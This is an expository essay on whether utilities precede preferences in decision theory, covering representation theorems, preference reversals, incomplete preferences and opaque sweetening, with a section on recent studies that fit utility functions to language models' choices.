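When an interviewer describes a health state and asks how many healthy years would be as good as a given number of years in that state, the participant has usually never considered the question. She may already have a view of how bad the state would be, and her answer may report that view. Or she may form a view only when asked, in which case the value did not exist before the question.

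The weighting rule suggests that values come before preferences. We value each consequence, weight the values by probability, and then prefer the act with the highest total. But Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage started with preferences between gambles and derived numbers for consequences from them. Decision theorists disagree about whether these methods measure something that already existed.

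### Realists and constructivists

Thoma calls the two sides realists and constructivists. Realists think utility is a real psychological quantity that helps explain what a person prefers. Constructivists think a utility function is only a convenient summary of the person's preferences. A realist can say that Savage's cook prefers the saucer *because* it has an expected utility of 0.935 and the bowl has only 0.9. A constructivist would say this explanation is backwards, because we chose the numbers to fit the cook's preferences.

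Early realists such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain. If rational people maximise their own expected pleasure, however, it can never be rational to accept less of it in order to make someone else happier. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz explains that Bentham and Mill used "utility" both for what a right act produces the most of, as in ethics, and for whatever motivates the agent, as in the theory of choice. They did not properly distinguish the two because they were inclined to think that pleasure was both.

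Most modern realists keep the quantity but no longer identify it with pleasure. Jeffrey's desirabilities are degrees of desire, and a person can strongly desire someone else's happiness. For Schwarz, utility combines everything that moves a person, including cravings, moral commitments and motives she is unaware of. He thinks these must add up to a single overall utility because she has to make a single choice and can't do one thing on moral grounds and another on emotional ones. A constructivist could reply that this shows only that she needs a ranking of her options.

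Savage presents his theory in the constructivist way, and the philosophers James Dreier and David Velleman have defended constructivism. On this view, a cook whose preferences violate the axioms and don't fit any utility function has no utilities, so we can't say that he is failing to maximise their expectation. A realist thinks the cook still has desires of various strengths, and can ask whether his choices serve them.

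The rule therefore amounts to different advice on the two views. Thoma points out that a constructivist can't tell anyone to maximise expected utility. A person whose preferences satisfy the axioms already does so by acting on them, and a person whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximise. The constructivist can only advise people to have preferences that satisfy the axioms, which makes the theory an account of coherent ends instead of how to achieve them. Velleman's reason for following this advice is that a person whose preferences fit one utility function is easier for herself and others to understand. A realist can advise people to work out how much they want each consequence and then calculate expected utility, but this is useful only to people who can tell how strong their desires are.

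In *Weighing Goods*, Broome instead takes utility to measure how good consequences are, whether or not anyone wants them. He applies the axioms to the relation "better than" rather than to an agent's preferences. Schwarz illustrates the difference with a woman whose abusive partner manipulates her into doing things that degrade her. She does them because she badly wants to please him. If utility measures desire, she may well be maximising expected utility, and the fault lies in her desires. On Broome's reading, she is choosing an act with a low expected utility.

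Broome's reading puts value before preference, but a similar question arises about goodness itself. Suppose we say that three lives contain 0, 45 and 100 units of good, and that the middle life for certain is better than an even chance of the other two. Then the utilities can't equal the amounts of good, because the average of 0 and 100 is more than 45. Broome is inclined to think we have put the wrong number on the middle life, because we have no clear idea of amounts of good apart from how they count when we weigh one prospect against another. On this view, if the middle life is better than the gamble, it must contain more than half as much good as the best life.

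### From the axioms to the rule

Schwarz's three-step argument for the weighting rule went from the axioms, through a representation theorem, to the claim that a rational person maximises expected utility. Realists have to defend the last step, which treats the function that the theorem produces as the person's own utility. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg criticise this kind of step. The theorem establishes only that *some* numbers fit her preferences, not that they match her beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg use the name "Representation Accuracy" for the assumption that they do match.

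The example of the walker with the umbrella shows why the assumption is doubtful. Suppose her preferences fit the first set of numbers below when we average those numbers in the usual way.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, free | 1 | 100 |
| Dry, encumbered | ½ | 10 |
| Wet | 0 | 1 |

Her preferences also fit the second set if we instead raise each number to the power of its probability and multiply the results. An even chance of being wet or free then scores 1^½ × 100^½ = 10, the same as being encumbered. If the chance of rain is 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home scores 1^0.6 × 100^0.4, or about 6.3, so she should take it. The first set leads to the same choice, because leaving it scores 0.4 and taking it scores ½. The two methods always agree, since each number in the second set is 100 raised to the power of the corresponding number in the first.

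But they describe different desires. In the first set, the step from wet to encumbered is as large as the step from encumbered to free. In the second it is a tenth as large. We can't tell from her preferences which set measures how strongly she wants each consequence, or whether either does. (Thoma reports that Lyle Zynda raised a similar problem about degrees of belief in 2000.)

A constructivist can answer that the question has no content. The first set of numbers is simpler to use, and "utility" is just our name for it. But this answer weakens the argument's conclusion. Easwaran (2014) notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that on this view the rule is a conceptual necessity, not a norm. If someone's preferences don't match the calculation, we have learned only that we assigned her the wrong numbers.

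Easwaran considers a compromise for people who mostly obey the axioms. We could find the utilities that fit most of a person's preferences and use them to correct the rest. He doubts that we can always separate the preferences to keep from those to correct, or explain why the first group should govern the second. Suppose the cook's answers to four standard gambles imply that he should accept a particular coin toss, but he refuses it. The cook could restore consistency by accepting the toss or by changing one of the four answers, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

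Realists need a separate argument that people should maximise the expectation of what they want. Thoma describes one from Richard Pettigrew. If utility includes everything a person cares about, it seems sensible for her to be guided by her best estimate of how much utility an act will bring. Bruno de Finetti showed that if a person's estimates are not probability-weighted averages, some other set of estimates is closer to the truth whatever happens. Suppose one ticket is worth 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and another is worth 1 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. A cautious person estimates the value of each at 0.4. One ticket will be worth 1 and the other 0, so her errors will be 0.6 and 0.4, and their squares add up to 0.52. If she had estimated both at 0.5, the squares would have added up to 0.50, so those estimates are closer to the truth whether or not it rains.

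This is a good argument about estimating. Buchak's cautious agent could accept it, agree that each ticket is worth 0.5 on average, and still prefer 0.45 for certain without misjudging how much utility to expect. Pettigrew needs the further claim that only this estimate should guide her.

### Starting from utilities

Easwaran offers realists another way to derive the rule. He assumes that consequences already have values and that the agent already has degrees of belief, and uses these to work out which acts she ought to prefer. For the degrees of belief, he relies on an argument of Joyce's that resembles de Finetti's. Joyce argues, without referring to preferences, that for any degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth however things turn out.

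The theory begins with *dominance*, the principle that an agent should prefer one act to another if the first has a better consequence in every state. Suppose she likes apples more than oranges and oranges more than nothing, and someone is about to draw a ball from an urn. She should prefer "an apple if the ball is black, an orange if not" to "an orange if the ball is black, nothing if not", however likely she thinks a black ball is.

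Few pairs of acts are this easy to compare, so Easwaran adds two cases in which she should be indifferent. In the first, two acts give the same consequences in corresponding, equally probable states. For example, she should be indifferent between winning a prize if a fair coin lands heads and winning it if a fair die shows an odd number. In the second, which he calls a trade-off, one act is better than the other by some amount in one set of states, worse by the same amount in an equally probable set, and equally good in all other states.

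If she should prefer A to B, and should be indifferent between B and C, then she should prefer A to C. We can get from dominance to the weighting rule by repeating this step. In the walker example, the utilities are 1, ½ and 0, and the chance of rain is 0.6. We divide the dry states into two parts with a probability of 0.2 each, and the rainy states into parts with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2.

| | Dry (0.2) | Dry (0.2) | Rain (0.4) | Rain (0.2) |
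|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one trade-off | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| After two | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After three | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Take the umbrella | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first trade-off moves 0.4 units of utility from all the dry states to the larger part of the rainy states, which is as probable as the dry states together. The other two each move 0.2 units from a different part of the dry states to the smaller part of the rainy states. She should be indifferent to all three changes, so leaving the umbrella is as good as having 0.4 units whatever happens. Taking it gives her 0.5 units whatever happens, which is better by dominance.

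Easwaran proves that if one act has a higher expected utility than another, a series of trade-offs and a final use of dominance will show that the agent should prefer the first. His proof requires that utilities and probabilities are real numbers, that the utilities of each act's consequences have upper and lower limits, and that we can keep dividing states into less probable ones. He also proves that the steps never lead to contradictory advice.

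The method can rank some gambles that the ordinary rule can't. If its prizes are in units of utility, the St Petersburg game has infinite expected utility. So does the same game with an added coin toss that adds three units on heads and subtracts one on tails, so the ordinary rule can't rank the two. But if we move 1.5 units from heads to tails, the second game is better than the first by 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 units on heads and −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 units on tails, so an agent should prefer it.

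Nobody could perform the acts in the middle rows of the umbrella table, yet Savage's theory requires the walker to have preferences about them. Easwaran requires only that there be facts about what she ought to prefer if she considered them. This is easier to accept, although some of the acts may still be contradictory when we describe their consequences fully.

Easwaran's construction depends mostly on the trade-off principle. Buchak's agent would reject this principle, because she gives more weight to improving a bad consequence than to improving a good one by the same amount. Easwaran suspects that a modified principle would yield Buchak's theory instead. The principle also assumes that differences in utility exist before any preferences between gambles. Easwaran doesn't say what in a person's mind determines these differences, and admits that an answer might lead back to a representation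 theorem. His construction shows what follows if people have such values, but doesn't establish that they have them.

### Reversing a preference by asking differently

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that they often don't. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they used pairs of bets with nearly the same average payout. One pair was:

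- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The first bet pays $3.95 on average and the second $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six pairs of this kind. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot.

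Suppose a student chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.70 and the long shot at $5. If her prices are accurate, she finds the long shot as good as $5, which is better than $3.70, which is as good as the safer bet. Yet she chose the safer bet, so no single ranking fits both her choice and her prices.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students hadn't taken imaginary bets seriously. They repeated the experiment with real money in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). The reversals persisted, mostly in one direction, whereas carelessness would have produced them in both. When participants chose the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher about 70% of the time, but when they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only about 13% of the time.

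Finer descriptions of the consequences don't help much here. Schwarz discusses Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, picks the red, and then refuses an offer of £1 to swap. His explanation is that she cares about giving up things she owns, so "giving up the red mug" belongs in the description. Selling either bet would equally involve giving something up, so the same concern should raise both selling prices without reversing their order.

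In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked participants to choose between bets, price them, and choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. If our student takes $4 over the long shot that she priced at $5, she has overpriced the long shot, and her choices may still be consistent. Of the reversals they could classify this way, nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone, and only about a tenth were real cycles of choices. When people have to answer in dollars, they seem to start from the $16 prize and adjust too little, much as people who answer in years give too much weight to years.

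A realist can treat this as a fault in one method of measurement. If pricing distorts the answer and choosing doesn't, the student's values may be consistent, and we should measure them by her choices. A constructivist can say much the same about her preferences. Slovic went further in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), arguing that people often have no ranking to report and build one while answering, so the way we ask helps determine what they prefer. If so, neither method is faulty, because there was no existing ranking to measure.

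Some later evidence supports him. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), they report that students with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Their offers followed a consistent order even though an irrelevant number had influenced the amounts. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the paper's experiments in 2014 and found a much weaker effect, so the keyboard figures may exaggerate how arbitrary people's values are.

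Experience also seems to make people more consistent. James Cox and David Grether found in 1996 that the lopsided pattern of reversals largely disappeared when people priced bets in repeated auctions. These people may have been discovering what they had wanted all along, or settling on values they could keep to. Either way, someone pricing her twentieth bet is better placed to give a consistent answer than someone hearing about a health state for the first time.

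Defenders of Savage often reply that experiments can't refute a theory of what people *ought* to prefer. Shafer disagrees, because he thinks Savage's argument for the theory depends on assumptions that experiments have refuted. For example, if the student is told to make her preferences consistent, she can look for the one that conflicts with the others, provided her preferences are already settled. But if she is making them up as she goes, she needs reasons to value the bets one way or another, and the axioms don't supply any.

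### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have recently asked the same questions about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can ask a model thousands of questions, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes in short texts, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

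They then fitted utilities to the choices by a method that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome's utility varies at random around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.4 and the standard deviations 0.6 and 0.8, the formula gives Φ(0.8), or about 79%. Choices between sure things can therefore yield an interval scale without any gambles, provided that the assumptions about random variation are right. A choice that goes one way 79% of the time reflects a smaller difference in utility than one that goes the same way 99% of the time, if the outcomes vary equally.

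The larger a model was, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's utilities quite well from its internal activity as it processed each outcome, which gives some support to a realist reading.

In a further test, the researchers fitted a utility to each lottery from the models' choices, as if it were another outcome, and compared this with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. Unlike a standard gamble, this procedure doesn't assume the weighting rule, so the two numbers could have differed by any amount. The average gap between them shrank as the models became more capable. The gap also shrank for outcomes with unstated probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was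 roughly the probability-weighted average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning, as Jeffrey's equation requires. For these outcomes, the size of the gap correlated at −0.68 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. These results show a trend towards the rule, but they don't show that any model follows it exactly.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a utility function's good fit to a model's choices shows much, since we can fit one to almost any fixed set of choices. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, each version containing more than the last of whatever made the outcome worth choosing. After checking the versions, they kept 100 of these sets. A model that chooses A over B, and an improved A over the original A, should also choose the improved A over B.

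When models chose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. A second test compared each of an outcome's seven versions with 30 other outcomes, and checked whether the model chose the outcome at least as often each time it improved. This held for only 59.5% of the comparisons on average, and for 80.1% with the best model. The test is strict, because one small drop at any of the six steps counts as a failure. If drops occurred independently, a drop at one step in twelve would be enough to produce the average result. But the test is also lenient in one way, because a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes it.

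Ajayi and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably more consistent. Letting a model reason before answering improved consistency more. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3% without reasoning and 58.2% with it, while the largest version scored 41.3% without reasoning. Reasoning might help a model apply values it already had, or it might equally help the model construct a consistent answer, as thinking about a health state may do for a person.

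A model's choices may be consistent without coming from a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict models' choices better than one, on material that includes jokes and dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. The experiments controlled for the order, wording and labels of the options. This result is a problem for constructivists as well as realists, because one utility function would then summarize the choices poorly.

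In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and how much the return varies. Replacing the labels "A" and "B" with random ones made no meaningful difference, but the order of the options did. When both options were the same investment, most models strongly favoured one position. On an index where 1 means treating both positions alike, nine of the twelve scored below 0.1.

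A language model gives each possible answer an internal score and converts the scores into probabilities of answering. Buchanan and Foster could read these scores directly for seven of the models, and they treat them as utilities. The scores seem to be what a realist wants, a quantity that exists before the choice and produces it. But they include the bonus for position, so Buchanan and Foster had to ask each question in both orders to remove it. Suppose option A scores 2 more than option B, but 1 less than B when the investments swap places. The advantage of the investment first listed as A is half the difference between 2 and −1, which is 1.5. The remaining 0.5 is the bonus for being listed as A.

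After this correction, every model chose an investment that was better in both respects, and transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1. The models did much worse when the researchers added a third investment that was clearly inferior to one of the others. Adding it should not have changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, but scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. This is a serious problem for the weighting rule, because a ranking alone can't determine the best gamble.

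Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a particular attitude to risk. They chose a utility function, calculated how often an agent with that function should choose each investment, and trained the model to match those frequencies. The model's later choices matched them closely. Here a utility function did come before the preferences, although the researchers, rather than the model, started with it.

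Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models that reasoned before answering complied more. One of these, a small version of Qwen3, switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum. Its utility for money was close to a straight line, unlike the curve Bernoulli proposed. This suggests that it was calculating the average payout and following a rule it had learned, which would satisfy the axioms whether or not it wanted money. When the researchers told it to feel even mild fear, it stopped gambling.

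If fitted utilities measure something like desire, they should affect what a model does when nobody is asking it to choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which reward each prompt had offered.

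| First prompt compared with second | Share of comparisons the first won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked reward, low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well, not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful reward, no reward | 40.5% |

The high-ranked rewards made no reliable difference and did no better than offering no reward. The models were capable of better work, since both prompts in the second row offered funding for a children's hospital and the models still wrote better when urged to. The idea that a model with nothing to lose by trying would already do its best for any worthwhile reward therefore does not explain the result.

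This counts against reading the fitted numbers as strengths of desire, at least in these models. It is less of a problem for constructivists, who don't claim that utilities explain anything. But they need numbers that summarize the agent's preferences between all her acts, and these fit only one kind of question. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but did not consistently predict how well they performed tasks. Advising someone where to donate resembles answering another question about which outcome is better much more than writing a good essay does.

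## Consequences that resist a single number

It isn't obvious that a rational person must have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. If she has to choose, she will still end up with one of the two outcomes, so a record of her choices looks as if it came from a complete ranking. Steele and Stefánsson observe that if preferences are just choices, completeness holds automatically. But most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that explains a choice, and a person may have to choose before she has reached any judgement.

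### Neither better nor equal

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives the example of a student who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays better, poetry would be more fulfilling, and she has no exact rate for trading pay against fulfilment. She prefers neither career, but she probably doesn't value them equally. If she did, any improvement to one of them, however small, would make her prefer it. But an extra £500 a year as a poet would probably leave her as undecided as before.

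Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the student, it runs:

1. She finds neither career better than the other.
2. She finds poetry with the extra £500 better than poetry without it.
3. She does not find poetry with the extra £500 better than law.
4. If law and poetry were equally good, anything better than poetry would be better than law. By 2 and 3, they are not equally good.

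So neither career is better, and they are not equally good. Chang traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who published a version in 1974. No pair of utilities can describe such a student, because two real numbers are either equal or one is greater. If law gets 10, poetry must also get 10, and poetry with the extra £500 must get more than 10, which contradicts the third step.

Philosophers disagree about what is going on in such cases. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, distinguishes three common views from her own.

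| View | What it implies about the two careers |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the student can't tell which. |
| Incomparability | No comparison between them holds. |
| Indeterminacy | "Better" is vague, and it is neither true nor false that one is better. |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. |

If the student is merely ignorant, each career has a utility and she needs to find out more. Chang replies with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You taste both and find neither better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't find it better than the sorbet. You are the authority on how things taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of. The reply is less convincing for careers, because the student knows little about how either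 would turn out, but it shows that ignorance can't explain every case.

Incomparability is also different from *incommensurability*, which is the lack of a common unit. No unit measures how much an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, yet the achievement clearly contributes more.

To argue for parity, Chang has to give a reason to think that the hard cases are comparable. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. A terrible painter was clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. We can imagine a series of painters from the terrible one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the one before. Chang thinks that such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. If neither was more creative and they were not equally creative,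 a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". A similar argument would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The objection is serious because Chang's argument depends on every step being safe, and each step in the heap argument looks just as safe. Chang has a separate reason for thinking that vagueness can't explain hard choices. If it were indeterminate which career was better, the student could reasonably settle the matter however she liked, and the choice would not be as hard as it is.

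The weighting rule faces the same difficulty whether the careers are incomparable or on a par, since real numbers can't represent either relation. The dispute matters more for whether the student can justify a choice. Chang thinks nobody can justify a choice between incomparable things, but that a choice between things on a par might still be justifiable.

These four views concern how good the careers are, not what the student wants. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Ryan Doody uses "ambivalence" for the student's state of mind, which need not match any belief she has about value. She could think one career must be better and still have no preference.

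### Several utility functions at once

We can describe an ambivalent person with a set of utility functions instead of one. She prefers one act to another only if every function in the set gives the first act a higher expected utility. (A common variant also allows ties, as long as at least one function scores the first act higher.) Suppose the student's set contains two functions, and an extra £500 a year raises utility by 0.01 on both.

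| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Poetry | 0 | 1 |
| Poetry with an extra £500 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Both functions rank poetry with the extra £500 above poetry without it, so she prefers it with the money. But they rank law and poetry differently, with or without the extra £500. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Each function also completes her preferences without contradiction. Steele and Stefánsson say most decision theorists require that, if someone's preferences have gaps, it must be possible to complete them this way.

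The set alone doesn't determine which career she should choose. One rule permits any act to which she prefers no alternative. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different rule, which permits an act only if at least one function ranks it highest. The rules give different results if she could also teach and teaching has a utility of 0.4 on both functions. The first rule permits teaching because she prefers neither law nor poetry to it. Levi's rule forbids it because law ranks highest on u₁ and poetry ranks highest on u₂. If she is willing to toss a coin between law and poetry, both rules forbid teaching, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 on both functions and she therefore prefers it to teaching.

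A more cautious rule is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Without the coin toss, that act is teaching, with a minimum of 0.4 against 0 for law and poetry. But the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every number in the u₁ column leaves the preferences that u₁ describes unchanged. The minimums, however, become 0 for law, 1 for poetry and 0.4 for teaching, so poetry becomes the choice under this rule. Anyone who uses the rule must first explain how to compare numbers from different functions. The rule that every function must agree avoids this problem because it requires no such comparisons.

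Gaps in a person's preferences can also cost her money. If the student has an offer of poetry with the extra £500, she might swap it for law, since she doesn't prefer what she is giving up. She might then swap law for poetry without the £500 for the same reason, leaving her £500 worse off. But her preferences don't require her to make either swap, unlike those of a traveller with cyclic preferences. She can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. Francis and Gustafsson note that money pumps against incomplete preferences require more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

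### The box with the dollar

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) calls attitudes like the student's insensitive to mild sweetening. These attitudes lead to a puzzle known as *opaque sweetening*. Suppose you have no preference between A and B, even if someone adds a dollar to either. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds A and which holds B, and the box on the right also holds a dollar.

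| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A | B |
| Right box | B and a dollar | A and a dollar |

Suppose one of your utility functions assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, the other assigns 0 to A and 1 to B, and a dollar adds 0.01 on both. The left box then has an expected utility of 0.5 on each function and the right box 0.51, so you prefer the right box. But if the coin landed heads, the left box holds A and the right box holds B plus a dollar, and if it landed tails, the left holds B and the right A plus a dollar. You have no preference in either case, so you know that you would stop preferring the right box if you saw what was inside.

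The main argument for taking the right box is that it offers the same chances of better things. Either box gives you an even chance of A or B, and the right one also gives you a dollar. This argument relies on *stochastic dominance*, a principle that is compelling when the prizes are sums of money. Francis and Gustafsson compare a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails with one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but anyone who likes money should choose it, because it doesn't matter which side of the coin brings which prize. Ralf Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), argues that we should apply the principle even when some outcomes are not comparable.

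Other philosophers, including Miriam Schoenfield, think you may decline the right box. One of their arguments is that you can defer to a better-informed version of yourself. If you knew how the coin had landed, you would not prefer the right box, so you needn't prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference can't be right in general. Suppose one ticket gives you A and a dollar on heads but only A on tails, and another does the reverse. You should be indifferent between the tickets now, even though you know your informed self would not be.

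Schoenfield argues that a choice between gambles matters only because of their outcomes, and that the right box can't give you an outcome you prefer to what is in the left one. Francis and Gustafsson think this argument treats a state as neutral whenever you prefer neither outcome in it. They test the idea on three gambles that depend on equally likely states, where A⁺ is A plus a dollar.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
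|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A⁺ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A⁺ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A⁺ |

In state 1 you prefer G₁'s outcome to G₂'s, and in the other two states you prefer neither. If those neutral states count for nothing, you should prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, you should prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. These preferences form a cycle, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes. Someone can avoid the cycle by claiming only that you *may* decline the dollar, and not that neutral states count for nothing, but she then needs another explanation of why you may decline it.

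Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for taking the dollar. Their argument turns on whether it matters to you which side of the coin brings A and which brings B. Let C be something worse than both A and B in every way you care about, as poison is worse than an apple or an orange. A and C are easy to compare, so you shouldn't mind whether you get A on heads and C on tails or the reverse. The same is true of B and C. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

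| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | C | B | A |
| Third | B | C | A |
| Fourth | B | A | C |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that A and C, or B and C, have swapped places, so you should be indifferent between all four. The first and last gambles both give you C in state 3 and differ only in the order of A and B. If we ignore the state they share, then you shouldn't mind which way round A and B go. The left box is therefore as good as a box with B on heads and A on tails. The right box gives you the same as that box plus a dollar, whichever way the coin lands, so you should take it.

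The argument relies on ignoring states in which two gambles have the same outcome, and Buchak's theory of risk doesn't allow us to ignore them. But her theory respects stochastic dominance, so an agent who follows it has a different reason to prefer a gamble on $4 or $2 to one on $3 or $1, and could extend that reason to the boxes. The case for taking the dollar is stronger, but accepting it means that we can't always derive a preference between acts from preferences between their consequences in each state.

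### An argument that there are no gaps

A weaker principle about outcomes, *negative dominance*, survives the puzzle of the boxes: one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The right box meets this condition because A with a dollar is better than A. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* that even this weak principle is hard to combine with incomparability.

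Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable, and a coin toss decides the lives of two people, Ann and Bob. (The plus sign means a slightly higher income.)

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann artist, Bob banker | Ann banker, Bob artist |
| Lottery 2 | Ann artist⁺, Bob artist | Ann banker, Bob banker |

Bob has an even chance of each life in both lotteries. So does Ann, but Lottery 2 gives her a little more money if she becomes an artist. Lottery 2 therefore gives Ann a better prospect and Bob an equally good one, so it must be the better lottery by a principle that Tarsney, Lederman and Spears call Personal Good.

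If the two lives are incomparable, a world with one artist and one banker is plausibly incomparable both with a world with two artists and with a world with two bankers. Giving one artist a little extra income doesn't change this. So no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, and by negative dominance Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1. To avoid the contradiction, we have to give up one of the two principles or accept that the lives are comparable. The argument also works when nonexistence takes the place of one of the lives, so it is also a problem for theories on which adding a person with a barely good life makes two populations incomparable.

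Someone who believes in incomparable lives will probably want to reject negative dominance. Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample in which a job comes with a choice between $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday and a mystery package. The mystery package is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, so on average it offers $150,000 and 30 days. The first package offers more pay and more holiday than that average, and it seems reasonable to prefer it to the mystery package without preferring it to either of the packages the mystery could turn out to be.

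A set of utility functions explains why. Suppose each function adds the salary to the value of the holiday, and the functions price a day's holiday at anything from $1,000 to $4,000. The first offer beats the package with 55 days only if a day is worth less than $3,000, and it beats the package with 5 days only if a day is worth more than about $1,333. The functions therefore differ on both comparisons, but they all rank the first offer above the gamble, which on average pays $10,000 less and gives five fewer days.

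The two careers have the same structure. The world with two artists is better than anything in Lottery 1 on a function that scores an artist's life at 1 and a banker's at 0, and the world with two bankers is better on a function with the scores reversed. Some outcome in Lottery 2 is better on every function, but which one depends on the function. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears suggest that defenders of incomparability could therefore adopt a weaker principle, which requires only that each way of completing the ranking yield some better outcome. They still think it would be surprising and significant if negative dominance were false.

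We could reject Personal Good instead. Suppose one lottery gives two people equally good lives however a coin lands, and another gives each of them a slightly better prospect but guarantees that one will do well and the other badly. An egalitarian may prefer the first, but that preference has nothing to do with incomparability, so it doesn't help much here. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears acknowledge that it seems backwards to settle how an artist's life compares with a banker's by appealing to principles about lotteries. The weaker form of negative dominance preserves most of the appeal of the original, so we can still deny that the two lives are comparable, though we have to give up a principle that looked harmless.

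### Losses that no gain can offset

An agent may also have a complete ranking that doesn't fit on one scale. Steele and Stefánsson ask whether you would risk your life for $10 at any probability of death. Many people think they would not. If they are right about themselves, their preferences violate continuity, because no chance of death is small enough to make the gamble as good as declining it.

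But the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. Suppose crossing adds a one in 50 million chance of being killed. If someone who maximises expected utility crosses for the $10, the difference in utility between living and dying must be finite, and less than about 50 million times the utility that $10 adds.

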